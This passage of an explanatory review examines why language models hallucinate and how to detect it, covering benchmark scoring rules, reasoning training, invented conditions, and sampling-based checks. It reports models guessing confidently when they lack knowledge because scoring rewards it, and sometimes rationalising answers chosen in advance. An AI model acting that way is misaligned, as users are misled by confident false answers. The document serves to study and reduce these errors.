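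Two hypothetical models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 4 of the 40 right and scores 64. The second model ranks higher, although it also gives 36 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score from answering is

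*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. At the 0.75 threshold, the guessing model above would score 64 − (36 × 3) = −44, while the abstaining model would keep its 60 points.

They want these thresholds in the mainstream tests, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if all the others reward guessing. Stating a threshold also lets evaluators check whether a model adjusts its behaviour, by comparing its accuracy and error rate at several values of *t*.

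The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but there is less evidence for the causal claim. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, but they did not train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules to see how much guessing each rule produced. Scoring rules have also begun to change. In the main index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, accuracy on its factual test counts for 10% and avoiding wrong guesses counts for 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

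### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced that factual test for Artificial Analysis. The original has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and business. A 3,000-question version followed in October 2026, without the questions that had become too easy.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals). The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to produce the right answer, not the share of all its answers that are false.

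Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model with a rate of 59% that answers 70% of the questions correctly gives wrong answers to 59% of the remaining 30%, or about 18% of all the questions.

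For two of these models, the full breakdown follows from published figures. Artificial Analysis also gives a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Combining the score with the hallucination rate gives these approximate results:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 50% |
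| Correct, out of all questions | 59% | 65% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 5% | 17% |
| Refused or partial, out of all questions | 37% | 17% |
| Wrong, out of questions answered in full | 7% | 21% |
| Score with no penalty for wrong answers | 59 | 65 |
| Score with a 1-point penalty (*t* = 0.5) | 54 | 48 |
| Score with a 3-point penalty (*t* = 0.75) | 45 | 13 |
| Score with a 9-point penalty (*t* = 0.9) | 18 | −91 |

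Opus 5.5 gets more questions right, but Carbon scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half a point. The scores in the two bottom rows hold only if the models would answer as they did on the actual test. A model whose instructions mentioned a 9-point penalty might well refuse more often. The right penalty depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

Developers can reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Those figures come from the older set of questions, so they can't safely be compared with November's 59%. OpenAI's own testing put GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2%, down from 12.2%, according to The Next Web (2026). Since the same model's rate was 4.2% on one measure and 51% on another, a quoted rate means little without the questions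 and the denominator used to calculate it.

### Facts the model gets right when asked separately

When a model guesses, it is filling a gap in its knowledge. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, the July 2026 study in which models often corrected themselves when asked about a fact in isolation, suggests that such gaps cause only a small share of the errors in reasoning chains. The researchers gave 2,500 mathematics problems to two Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters each, one of them a reasoning model, and used a much larger Qwen3 model to locate the faulty steps.

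The ordinary model solved 66.3% of the problems. In 22.8% it made a context-sensitive factual error, meaning that it got the same fact right when asked about it separately. In 7.1% the faulty step contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Only 3.8% were knowledge gaps, where the model also failed the separate question. Context-sensitive errors made up 68% of the failures, or 59% when gpt-oss-120b was the judge instead.

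These proportions probably don't carry over to law or medicine. School and competition problems require few obscure facts, so they expose few gaps in a model's knowledge. The study also uses "factual" broadly. The judge's instructions give 7 × 8 = 54 as an example of a factual error, but that slip is more like miscounting the years in the limitation example than inventing the statutory period.

Chance also complicates the design, because a model that picks its words partly at random may get the same question wrong once and right the next time, regardless of context. One correct answer when the question is asked by itself therefore does not prove that the context caused the original error.

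A second experiment tests the effect of context more directly. The researchers had the large Qwen3 model add related but irrelevant conditions to problems without changing the answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1% for the ordinary model and from 94.8% to 81.5% for the reasoning model. On two harder sets, accuracy fell by 6 to 8.4 percentage points. Irrelevant material clearly interferes with solving a problem, but this experiment doesn't show how many of the errors in the first experiment it caused.

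The researchers then used agreement between attempts to train models. For each training problem, the model writes eight solutions. It then compares every step with each of the other seven solutions and scores the step +1 if the other solution supports it, −1 if the other solution contradicts it and 0 otherwise. In the step's total, solutions with a correct final answer have a weight of 0.8 and the rest 0.2. Suppose a step gives the limitation period as five years, and four correct solutions contradict it while three incorrect ones support it. Its total is (−4 × 0.8) + (3 × 0.2) = −2.6. Steps with low totals receive less of the credit when a solution succeeds and more of the blame when it fails.

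After this training, the ordinary model solved 72.2% of the problems, and context-sensitive errors fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of all cases. Knowledge gaps fell only from 3.8% to 3.2%, as one would expect, because comparing a model's attempts with one another adds no outside information. The benefit over other training methods was smaller, with an average score across seven mathematics and hallucination benchmarks 1 to 1.8 points above that of the best competing method. Training also took over 40% longer than with the standard method. The researchers tested only models with 4 or 8 billion parameters.

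A checker can test a doubtful fact from a model's chain of reasoning by asking the model about it in a new conversation, without the surrounding argument. This requires no additional training. If the answer differs from the one in the chain, at least one of them is wrong. If the two agree, the fact may still be false, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

### Which facts to check first

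Models seldom make mistakes about facts that appear very often in their training text, such as Einstein's birthday. The facts below are worth checking even when the rest of the answer is sound. The evidence is most direct for names, citations and dates. Exact figures and recent changes are included based on the reasoning above rather than on a test of those categories.

- Rare names, and obscure details about better-known ones. Check that the person, company or case exists, and then check the particular claim about it. A real name does not make the claim true.
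- Citations, including titles, authors, courts, years and page numbers. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong titles, each on a believable subject. All three also gave the wrong year, though one named the right university.
- Dates. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Dates in a document that the user has supplied are easier to check, but the model can still copy them wrongly.
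- Exact figures, such as doses, prices, percentages and statutory limits. Like a birthday, an exact figure has one right value and many plausible wrong ones. A model may know the rough size of a number and invent the rest of the digits.
- Recent changes to laws, guidelines, prices or office-holders. The training text may contain thousands of statements of the old rule and few or none of the new one. The model may then give the old rule every time, in a new conversation as well as in the chain, so only a current source will reveal the error.

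## Judging where the reasoning is likely to fail

Looking up the facts in a chain of reasoning leaves the steps between them unchecked. Steps go wrong for several reasons. Training may reward a right answer however the model reached it. The model may respond to a problem's wording rather than its structure, or add conditions to the problem or drop some. It may also settle on an answer first and then write steps that lead to it.

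### Rewards that score only the final answer

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each receives an outcome reward. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the solution is assigned that same advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

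Suppose a model makes four attempts at the limitation problem, where the true period is six years and the claim is in time:

| Attempt | Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years, counted correctly | Right | 1 | +1 |
| Five years, miscounted so that the errors cancel | Right | 1 | +1 |
| Six years, miscounted | Wrong | 0 | −1 |
| Five years, counted correctly | Wrong | 0 | −1 |

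The false "five years" gains as much from the second attempt as it loses from the fourth, and the true "six years" has no net gain either, so training on these four attempts reinforces neither. Errors rarely cancel out this neatly, so over many problems sound steps should earn more reward than unsound ones. The signal is weaker on yes-or-no questions, where unsound reasoning has a good chance of reaching the right answer.

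Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, give a mathematical account of how rewarding only the final answer could lead to hallucination. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers correctly. In the simplest version of the training method, wrong answers produce no update, so the standard deviation of the updates is √((1 − *p*)/*p*) times their average. At *p* = 0.5 the two are equal, but at *p* = 0.01 the standard deviation is about ten times the average, and training becomes erratic.

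They add that a model has to keep trying varied answers to find one that earns a reward, which raises the risk of false statements. A model that always gives the same wrong answer always gets zero reward, so training doesn't change it. The same happens in GRPO when every attempt in a group fails, because all the advantages are then zero.

The argument explains well why training may leave a wrong answer in place. It explains new errors less well, because only the point about varied answers predicts any, and the proof does not estimate how many.

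Rewarding individual steps gives the model more to learn from, but no single checker catches every fault. In their survey of both kinds of reward, Yu and colleagues point out that a checker of rules and calculations can miss a false premise, while a checker of facts can miss an invalid inference. A checker may also reject valid but unusual reasoning, or teach the model to write in a style that scores well. Models that score steps, known as process reward models, can also check finished chains of reasoning.

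*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that accuracy on school mathematics differed by nearly 10 percentage points depending on whether the model was rewarded only for its steps or only for its answers. The paper recommends supervising both. The model had only 0.5 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large models or to other subjects.

### Invented and dropped conditions

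In the main experiment of Heyman and Zylberberg's graph-colouring study, each prompt listed the connections, or edges, between eight points, and the model had to determine whether four colours were enough to give connected points different colours. Of the 500 problems, 306 had a solution, and each model tried every problem five times in each of two wordings.

In most of the errors, the model declared a solvable problem impossible. In a new test that held the number of edges constant, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer errors on the graphs that should have required more searching. This is evidence against the explanation Heyman and Zylberberg had favoured in earlier work, that the model gave up before trying enough colourings.

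The models often mentioned edges that were not in the prompt, which suggested another cause. Each extra edge rules out some colourings, so a few invented ones can make a solvable problem impossible. The researchers counted how many of the wrong "impossible" answers would have been right if the invented edges had existed. This was true of 33 of 39 for DeepSeek-R1 in the mathematical wording and 15 of 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the other wording. For Grok 3 Mini at low effort, it was true of only 17 of 143, so most of that model's errors need another explanation.

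Gemini did not reveal its reasoning trace, so the researchers had to look for invented edges in the explanation it gave with its answer. Gemini might have invented such an edge to justify an answer of "impossible" that it had already reached. A further experiment avoided this problem by using only final answers. The models most often invented an edge between the two highest-numbered points, 6 and 7, so the researchers built solvable graphs that would become impossible if that edge were added. Almost every model made more errors on these than on other solvable graphs with the same number of edges, which is good evidence that the invented edges caused wrong answers.

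Outcome rewards cannot be the whole cause, because models had the same fault before reasoning models existed. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4 on checking finished graph colourings. GPT-4 typically picked two points of the same colour with no edge between them and claimed that they were connected. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that models may fail to distinguish the prompt from their own less reliable text, though they did not test this.

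More reasoning effort greatly reduced errors. At high effort, in 2,500 attempts each, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no errors with the mathematical wording. With the other wording, o3-mini made two errors and Grok 3 Mini made five. Their error rates rose again with 12 points and six colours, to at most a few percent, and most of the errors were still false claims of impossibility. These rates are out of date because all the models are from 2024 and early 2025.

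Dropped conditions are harder to detect, because the checker has to notice something missing. For this reason, Heyman and Zylberberg did not count forgotten edges. A forgotten edge would tend to produce an invalid colouring, and invalid colourings were rarer, so models probably forgot edges less often than they invented them in this task. Yu and colleagues describe a related fault in systems that translate mathematics into a form a computer can check. These systems may silently repair a faulty statement and then prove the repaired version.

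A checker can catch both faults by listing the conditions in the question and comparing them with those the chain uses. If the contract in the limitation example had a clause shortening the period to four years, a chain that left out the clause could be valid at every step and still reach the wrong answer.

### Surface wording and conclusions chosen in advance

Heyman and Zylberberg also presented the same graph problems, with their logic unchanged, as a story about friends who did not want to wear the same colour of shirt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on more than 10% of attempts at solvable problems in the mathematical wording and more than 20% in the story. Several other models also did worse on the story, perhaps because their training contained more problems in explicitly mathematical language, though Grok 3 Mini at low effort did better on it.

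These differences show that wording affects the reasoning, but not that the model recognised a familiar type of problem and applied a remembered solution, which is what people usually mean by pattern matching. In either case, a checker can test the reasoning by changing the names or the setting while keeping the conditions the same. If the answer changes, at least one of the chains of reasoning is wrong.

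Reasoning backwards from a conclusion is hard to spot because every step may seem to support the answer. A clear example is the factorisation GPT-4 invented in the 2023 snowballing experiments. Even a model that writes its steps first may favour one answer from the start. Yu and colleagues cite some studies in which the written reasoning influenced the answer and others in which it rationalised the answer.

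Changing a decisive fact reveals more about a model's reasoning than reading the trace does. If the buyer had sued in 2026 instead of 2024, the claim would be out of time. A model that still concludes the claim is in time, and gives new, plausible reasons, is probably not relying on the dates.

### Whether reasoning models hallucinate more

Developers' reports conflict. DeepSeek reported that R1 improved on the factual test SimpleQA, while OpenAI reported more hallucination in o3 than in the earlier o1. Two academic studies from May 2025 also seem to conflict.

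Li and Ng compared six reasoning models with six ordinary counterparts and found more hallucination in the reasoning models on three benchmarks. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that test whether models repeat common human falsehoods, and HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese. Another model judges whether the answers to both are truthful. The third benchmark, the question-answering part of HaluEval, requires the model to pick the correct one of two candidate answers.

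Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared 12 pairs of models on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Both studies include the pair DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. R1 did worse than V3 on all three of Li and Ng's benchmarks but better on both of Yao and colleagues' question sets. Li and Ng also tested GPT-4o and o1, which were not among their six pairs, and o1, the reasoning model, did better on every benchmark. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct answers.

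| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | GPT-4o | o1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 53.0 | 45.2 | 59.0 | 62.4 |
| HaluEval | 70.6 | 51.8 | 62.6 | 70.2 |
| HalluQA | 59.1 | 51.1 | 53.1 | 56.0 |
| SimpleQA | 23.8 | 28.5 | not tested | not tested |
| TriviaQA | 76.8 | 79.0 | not tested | not tested |

Some of the HaluEval scores are hard to interpret. Guessing at random between two answers would score about 50%, yet a small reasoning model based on Qwen scored 11.6% and one based on Llama scored 14.6%. Lack of knowledge alone would not produce scores so far below chance. Part of the gap may come from incomplete or badly formatted answers, which are a different kind of failure from getting a fact wrong.

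Li and Ng sorted 200 HaluEval questions by hand to see what had gone wrong. The most common cause was an error in the intermediate reasoning. The second most common was a final answer that contradicted correct reasoning. In a third group, which they call "overthink", the trace contained reasoning that led to the right answer, but the model continued and ended with a wrong one. The rest included incomplete outputs.

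All 200 were questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, so the sample shows how R1 failed on them but leaves out the questions on which reasoning helped. Finding a bad step also doesn't show what caused it. Li and Ng hypothesize that the cause is training that rewards only the final answer.

Yao and colleagues grouped their pairs by training recipe. Some developers first fine-tune a model on long worked solutions and then apply reinforcement learning. Others use only reinforcement learning, or only fine-tuning, usually on text from a stronger reasoning model (a method known as distillation). Compared with the ordinary models, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

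| Recipe | Pairs | Change on SimpleQA | Change on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

The two studies partly agree. Four of Li and Ng's six reasoning models were distilled from R1, and Yao and colleagues also found that such models tend to lose accuracy. The studies disagree mainly about R1 itself, where the choice of benchmark seems to matter most.

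The recipes may not be the cause, however. Yao and colleagues compared released models instead of training their own, so the data and the length of training differed between groups. They also measured accuracy, which counts both refusals and false answers as failures. DeepMath-Zero, a model trained only with reinforcement learning, kept repeating the same flawed thought in the traces for 17.8% of its wrong SimpleQA answers, compared with 5.6% for a model trained with the full recipe. In another 4.6%, the answer did not match the trace, compared with 1.0% for the other model. Most of the wrong answers showed neither fault.

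It seems unlikely that the models lost accuracy simply because training overwrote what they knew. If it had, the models whose parameters changed most should have lost the most accuracy. DeepMath-Zero changed least of the four models that Yao and colleagues measured, but its TriviaQA score fell by 20.1 points. The paper also reports that harmful training recipes erased the models' internal signs of uncertainty. That claim needs retesting, because nine of the ten figures in the supporting table are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies.

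### What a decisive comparison needs

Yu and colleagues examined 58 sources for evidence that one specified change improves reasoning while making a model less reliable on facts. They took 34 from their own collection and found 24 through further searches. None of the sources met their criterion, even when they relaxed the requirements for thresholds and for reporting uncertainty.

The criterion compares a changed system with a control. Let Δ*R* be the change in reasoning ability and Δ*F* the change in factual reliability, with higher scores better on both. The harmful trade-off exists if

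Δ*R* > δ*ᵣ* and Δ*F* < −δ*f*

where δ*ᵣ* and δ*f* are the smallest gain and loss that matter. Researchers have to choose both before the test, and the statistical uncertainty must lie wholly on the right side of them. Suppose they choose 2 points for reasoning and 1 point for facts. A change that raises mathematics scores by 5 points, with an interval from 3 to 7, passes the first condition. If it lowers factual accuracy by 3 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 5.5, it does not pass the second, because the true loss could be smaller than 1 point.

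The two systems must also be alike in every other respect. To test the effect of outcome rewards, researchers could train copies of one base model on the same problems for the same time, changing only the reward. They would repeat the training several times, because chance affects the result, then test all the copies on the same reasoning problems and factual questions, using the same grader. They should count refusals separately, since a model can make fewer false statements by answering less often.

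Each existing study lacks part of this. Yao and colleagues' pairs differ in data and rewards as well as recipe. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* compares rewards, but only on mathematics. Studies of long answers face another difficulty, because a model that writes more makes more claims that can be wrong.

Failing to find a matched comparison does not show that reasoning training is safe. The survey's collection was not exhaustive, and a study not designed to detect the trade-off cannot rule it out. The criterion also leaves out cases that matter to users. Someone who replaces V3 with R1 for a task like HaluEval may get more wrong answers, whether the cause is the reward, the data or something else. A model that gets worse at facts without getting better at reasoning would not meet the criterion either, but it would still be less reliable.

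### Longer thinking in the same model

Some models let the user turn thinking on or off, which allows a closer comparison because the parameters stay the same. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that thinking helps considerably even on factual questions with no steps to work through, such as who administers an island. With thinking on, models gave correct answers they would otherwise hardly ever reach. One reason is that related facts in the trace help the model recall the one it needs.

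The same process can mislead. When the trace contained invented facts, the final answer was more likely to be wrong. Yu and colleagues caution that the researchers only observed the invented facts and did not insert them. Hard questions may produce both invented facts and wrong answers, without one causing the other. But Gekhman and colleagues improved accuracy by favouring traces whose factual statements contained no hallucinations, so the facts in a trace are worth checking whether or not they cause the errors.

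Thinking mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which tested models including Gemini 3 and GPT-5, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts it had not stored. More thinking is therefore a poor substitute for a source when the fact is recent or very obscure.

Average accuracy can also rise while some correct answers become wrong. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models on TriviaQA questions with thinking off and then on. The last column shows how many of the answers that were right without thinking became wrong with it.

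| Parameters | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 12.3% | 5.4% | 6.9 points | 22% |
| 4 billion | 12.2% | 5.8% | 6.3 points | 15% |
| 8 billion | 11.7% | 7.5% | 4.2 points | 14% |
| 14 billion | 10.5% | 6.8% | 3.7 points | 11% |
| 32 billion | 10.2% | 6.3% | 4.0 points | 10% |

With thinking off, one model correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island. With thinking on, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. When a model was right with thinking off but wrong with it on, its reasoning trace often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". Thinking did not cause every change in the table, because some answers would differ between two runs with the same setting.

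### Training fixes

Wang and colleagues' remedy, MARGO, changes the group of attempts that GRPO compares. For each question, the model makes six attempts with thinking and two that answer directly. A correct answer receives a reward of +1 and any other response −1, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting. If all six thinking attempts wrongly say the United Kingdom and both direct attempts correctly say Australia, the average reward is −0.5. Each thinking attempt then has an advantage of about −0.58 and each direct attempt about +1.73. In a group of only the thinking attempts, all the rewards would be equal, so the model would learn nothing.

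On six sets of factual questions, MARGO raised average accuracy from 22.8% to 25.5% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 27.6% to 29.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data reached 23.3% and 27.9%. Mathematics scores rose by 0.5 and 1.5 points. The gain almost disappeared when the researchers chose training questions at random instead of using ones for which thinking made a clear difference.

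The method teaches a model when to trust its direct answer, but not to abstain. "I don't know" scores −1, the same as a false answer, so the model still does better on average by guessing.

Li and Ng's remedy checks individual steps during training. A separate model compares each sentence of a chain with passages from Wikipedia. The sentence scores +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. These scores are part of the reward, and they can also reverse the advantage of a single sentence. This makes a false sentence less likely even if its chain succeeded, and a true sentence more likely even if its chain failed. With suitable evidence, the method would distinguish "five years" from "six years" in the four attempts at the limitation problem.

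After this training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 65.2% to 89.5% on a set of school mathematics problems. Much of that improvement could come from any reinforcement learning. In a closer comparison, the method still beat training with answer rewards alone on one mathematics benchmark and on HaluEval. However, it needs evidence for each question, and it gives zero to a sentence that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, even if that sentence does not follow from the one before.

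*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of factual questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. It concluded that, by default, the models do not reason as well as they can when recalling facts. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to factual questions can improve this reasoning. The text that helps a model recall a fact need not be a logical argument, so a reasoning trace can help recall and still explain the answer poorly.

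### Choosing a model and a reasoning setting

The label "reasoning model" is a poor guide to factual reliability. Current models differ widely in how often they guess wrongly, and outsiders can't easily judge how training recipes affect closed models. Results from the exact model on a similar task, at the reasoning setting the user will have, are a better guide. Small distilled models deserve extra caution on facts, even when their mathematics scores are high.

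When the question contains everything the model needs, as in a calculation or a scheduling problem, a higher reasoning setting is usually better. The most useful check is then to compare the conditions in the model's reasoning with those in the question, especially in long lists of similar items.

When the answer depends on recall, thinking is still likely to help on average, but a document that contains the fact helps more than a longer trace. If no source is at hand, the user can ask once with thinking and once without. In the tests of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, exactly one of the two answers was right on about 19% of the questions, and in about 61% of those cases it was the answer given with thinking. That is too close to an even chance to settle a disagreement, so a disagreement is a reason to look the fact up. Answers that agree may both be wrong too, since neither answer was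 right on 36% of the questions.

An organisation that plans to use a model regularly can run the same comparison on its own past cases. It should count how many answers thinking corrected, how many it made wrong, and how many refusals occurred at each setting. A higher thinking setting that corrects ten minor errors but introduces one missed deadline may be the worse choice, even though its average accuracy is higher.

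## Repeated sampling and other signs of uncertainty

Comparing a model's answers with and without thinking is a small test of whether its answer is stable. Asking the same question ten times is a larger test, and it requires no source or knowledge of the subject. Other signs of uncertainty are the confidence a model states, the probabilities it assigns to its words, and patterns in its internal activity. All these checks work best on errors that change from one attempt to the next, and a model that gives the same false answer every time can pass nearly all of them.

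### Taking a majority vote

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the standard procedure, which researchers call self-consistency:

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Run the prompt several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, so that the chains can take different routes.
3. Extract the final answer from each chain.
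4. Return the most common answer.

The procedure needs no extra training, labelled examples or second model. In the 2022 tests, it outperformed a single reasoning chain on all four language models.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five independent samples is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if at least three samples are, which has probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

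At *p* = 0.7 the vote is right about 84% of the time. At *p* = 0.4 it is right only about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single sample. Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not that answer is right.

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If 40% of samples are right and the rest split evenly among three wrong answers, the right answer will win a large enough vote, but it will lose if the other 60% all give the same wrong answer.

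As with thinking, voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on individual questions. If half the questions have *p* = 0.7 and half have *p* = 0.4, a vote of five raises average accuracy from 55% to about 58% but lowers accuracy on every question in the second half. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found this pattern in two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. With 64 samples per question, average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but accuracy fell on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions, respectively.

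Some of those losses are trivial, such as on a question that a single sample gets right 2% of the time and the vote never gets right. Others are large, up to 47 percentage points.

Voting over repeated samples often changes few of a strong model's answers. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 97.4% of the 77 questions in an official American law school admission test, and voting did not change its score. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of its first answers and made no correct answer wrong.

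### Measuring disagreement in free text

Counting votes among sampled answers is easy when each answer is a number or a letter. Answers written as sentences can mean the same thing in different words, so a checker has to compare their meanings.

SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, compares each sentence of a model's answer with several other answers the model gave to the same prompt. In one version, a second model estimates the probability that each of the other answers contradicts the sentence. The sentence's score is the average of these probabilities, so a high score marks a claim that the first model does not make consistently.

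Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and group those that imply each other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong in one group. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Suppose that six of ten answers about the limitation period are "six years", three are "five years" and one is "four years". Then *H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). *H* is highest, at about 2.30, when all ten answers differ in meaning. It is 0 when all ten are "five years", even though that answer is false.

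This version uses only counts. The standard version also uses the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, but the two performed similarly.

Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for an entropy based on exact wording. The models are now old, but the comparison shows that ignoring differences in phrasing improves detection.

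The method can also group answers wrongly. When some answers gave a launch date as 1 October 1998 and others only as 1998, it put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer. Farquhar and colleagues also limit their claim to what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. The method does not help with misconceptions the model learned from its training text.

### Comparing chains step by step

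A vote on final answers can hide disagreement about the facts behind them. Here are five invented chains for the limitation claim:

| Chain | Period | Time runs out | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six years | March 2025 | In time |
| 2 | Five years | March 2025 | In time |
| 3 | Six years | March 2025 | In time |
| 4 | Five years | March 2024 | Out of time |
| 5 | Six years | March 2025 | In time |

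Four of the five chains reach the same answer, but they split three to two on the period. A checker who compares the steps learns to look up the statute, and also sees that chain 2 reached the majority answer by miscounting.

Farquhar and colleagues automate a similar comparison for long passages. Their software splits a passage into factual claims, and for each claim a model writes questions that the claim would answer. The model that wrote the passage answers each question three times, and the software computes the entropy over those answers and the original claim. If the claim is "five years" and the new answers are six, six and five, the four answers form two groups of two, so the entropy is 0.69 nats. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, this method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

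The new answers should not start from the disputed text, or they may all share its false premise. Facts are easier to compare than inferences, since two sound chains of reasoning can reach the same conclusion by different steps. Voting on each move in the million-step Hanoi puzzle avoided this problem because every sample was an answer to the same small question.

### Why a model repeats the same error

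The calculation for five samples treats them as independent, but they come from one model with one prompt. Every sample can inherit an outdated rule from the training text or a false premise from the prompt. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how much this reduces the value of *N* votes:

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Here *N*ₑ is the effective number of independent votes and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two samples. At ρ = 0.3, eight samples count as about 2.6 independent votes, and *N*ₑ never exceeds 3.3 however many samples are drawn. The paper, which concerns competition mathematics, concludes that giving each sample a different strategy, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, does not solve this problem.

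Much of the correlation may come from a model's fixed tendency to give certain answers to a particular question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated how often a model gave each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent draws at those rates. For five open models, the simulation reproduced almost all the agreement among wrong answers. Taking more samples from such a model gives a more precise estimate of those rates but does not make the wrong answers less likely.

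Thinking makes the remaining errors more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with thinking on and off, taking eight samples per problem. The study measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

where *n* is the number of wrong samples and *n*ₐ is the number that give wrong answer *a*. If six samples are wrong, with four saying five years and two saying four years, *C* = (12 + 2)/30, or about 0.47. Turning thinking on raised *C* in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.61 to 0.74 for the larger model on GPQA Diamond. The models with thinking also made fewer errors, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that caused trouble in both settings. *C* was again higher with thinking in all nine comparisons that had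 enough data.

This did not make voting less useful overall. With thinking on, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. On the main mathematics benchmark, voting achieved about a quarter of the improvement still possible, with or without thinking. However, disagreement among samples is a weaker warning sign for the errors that remain with thinking on.

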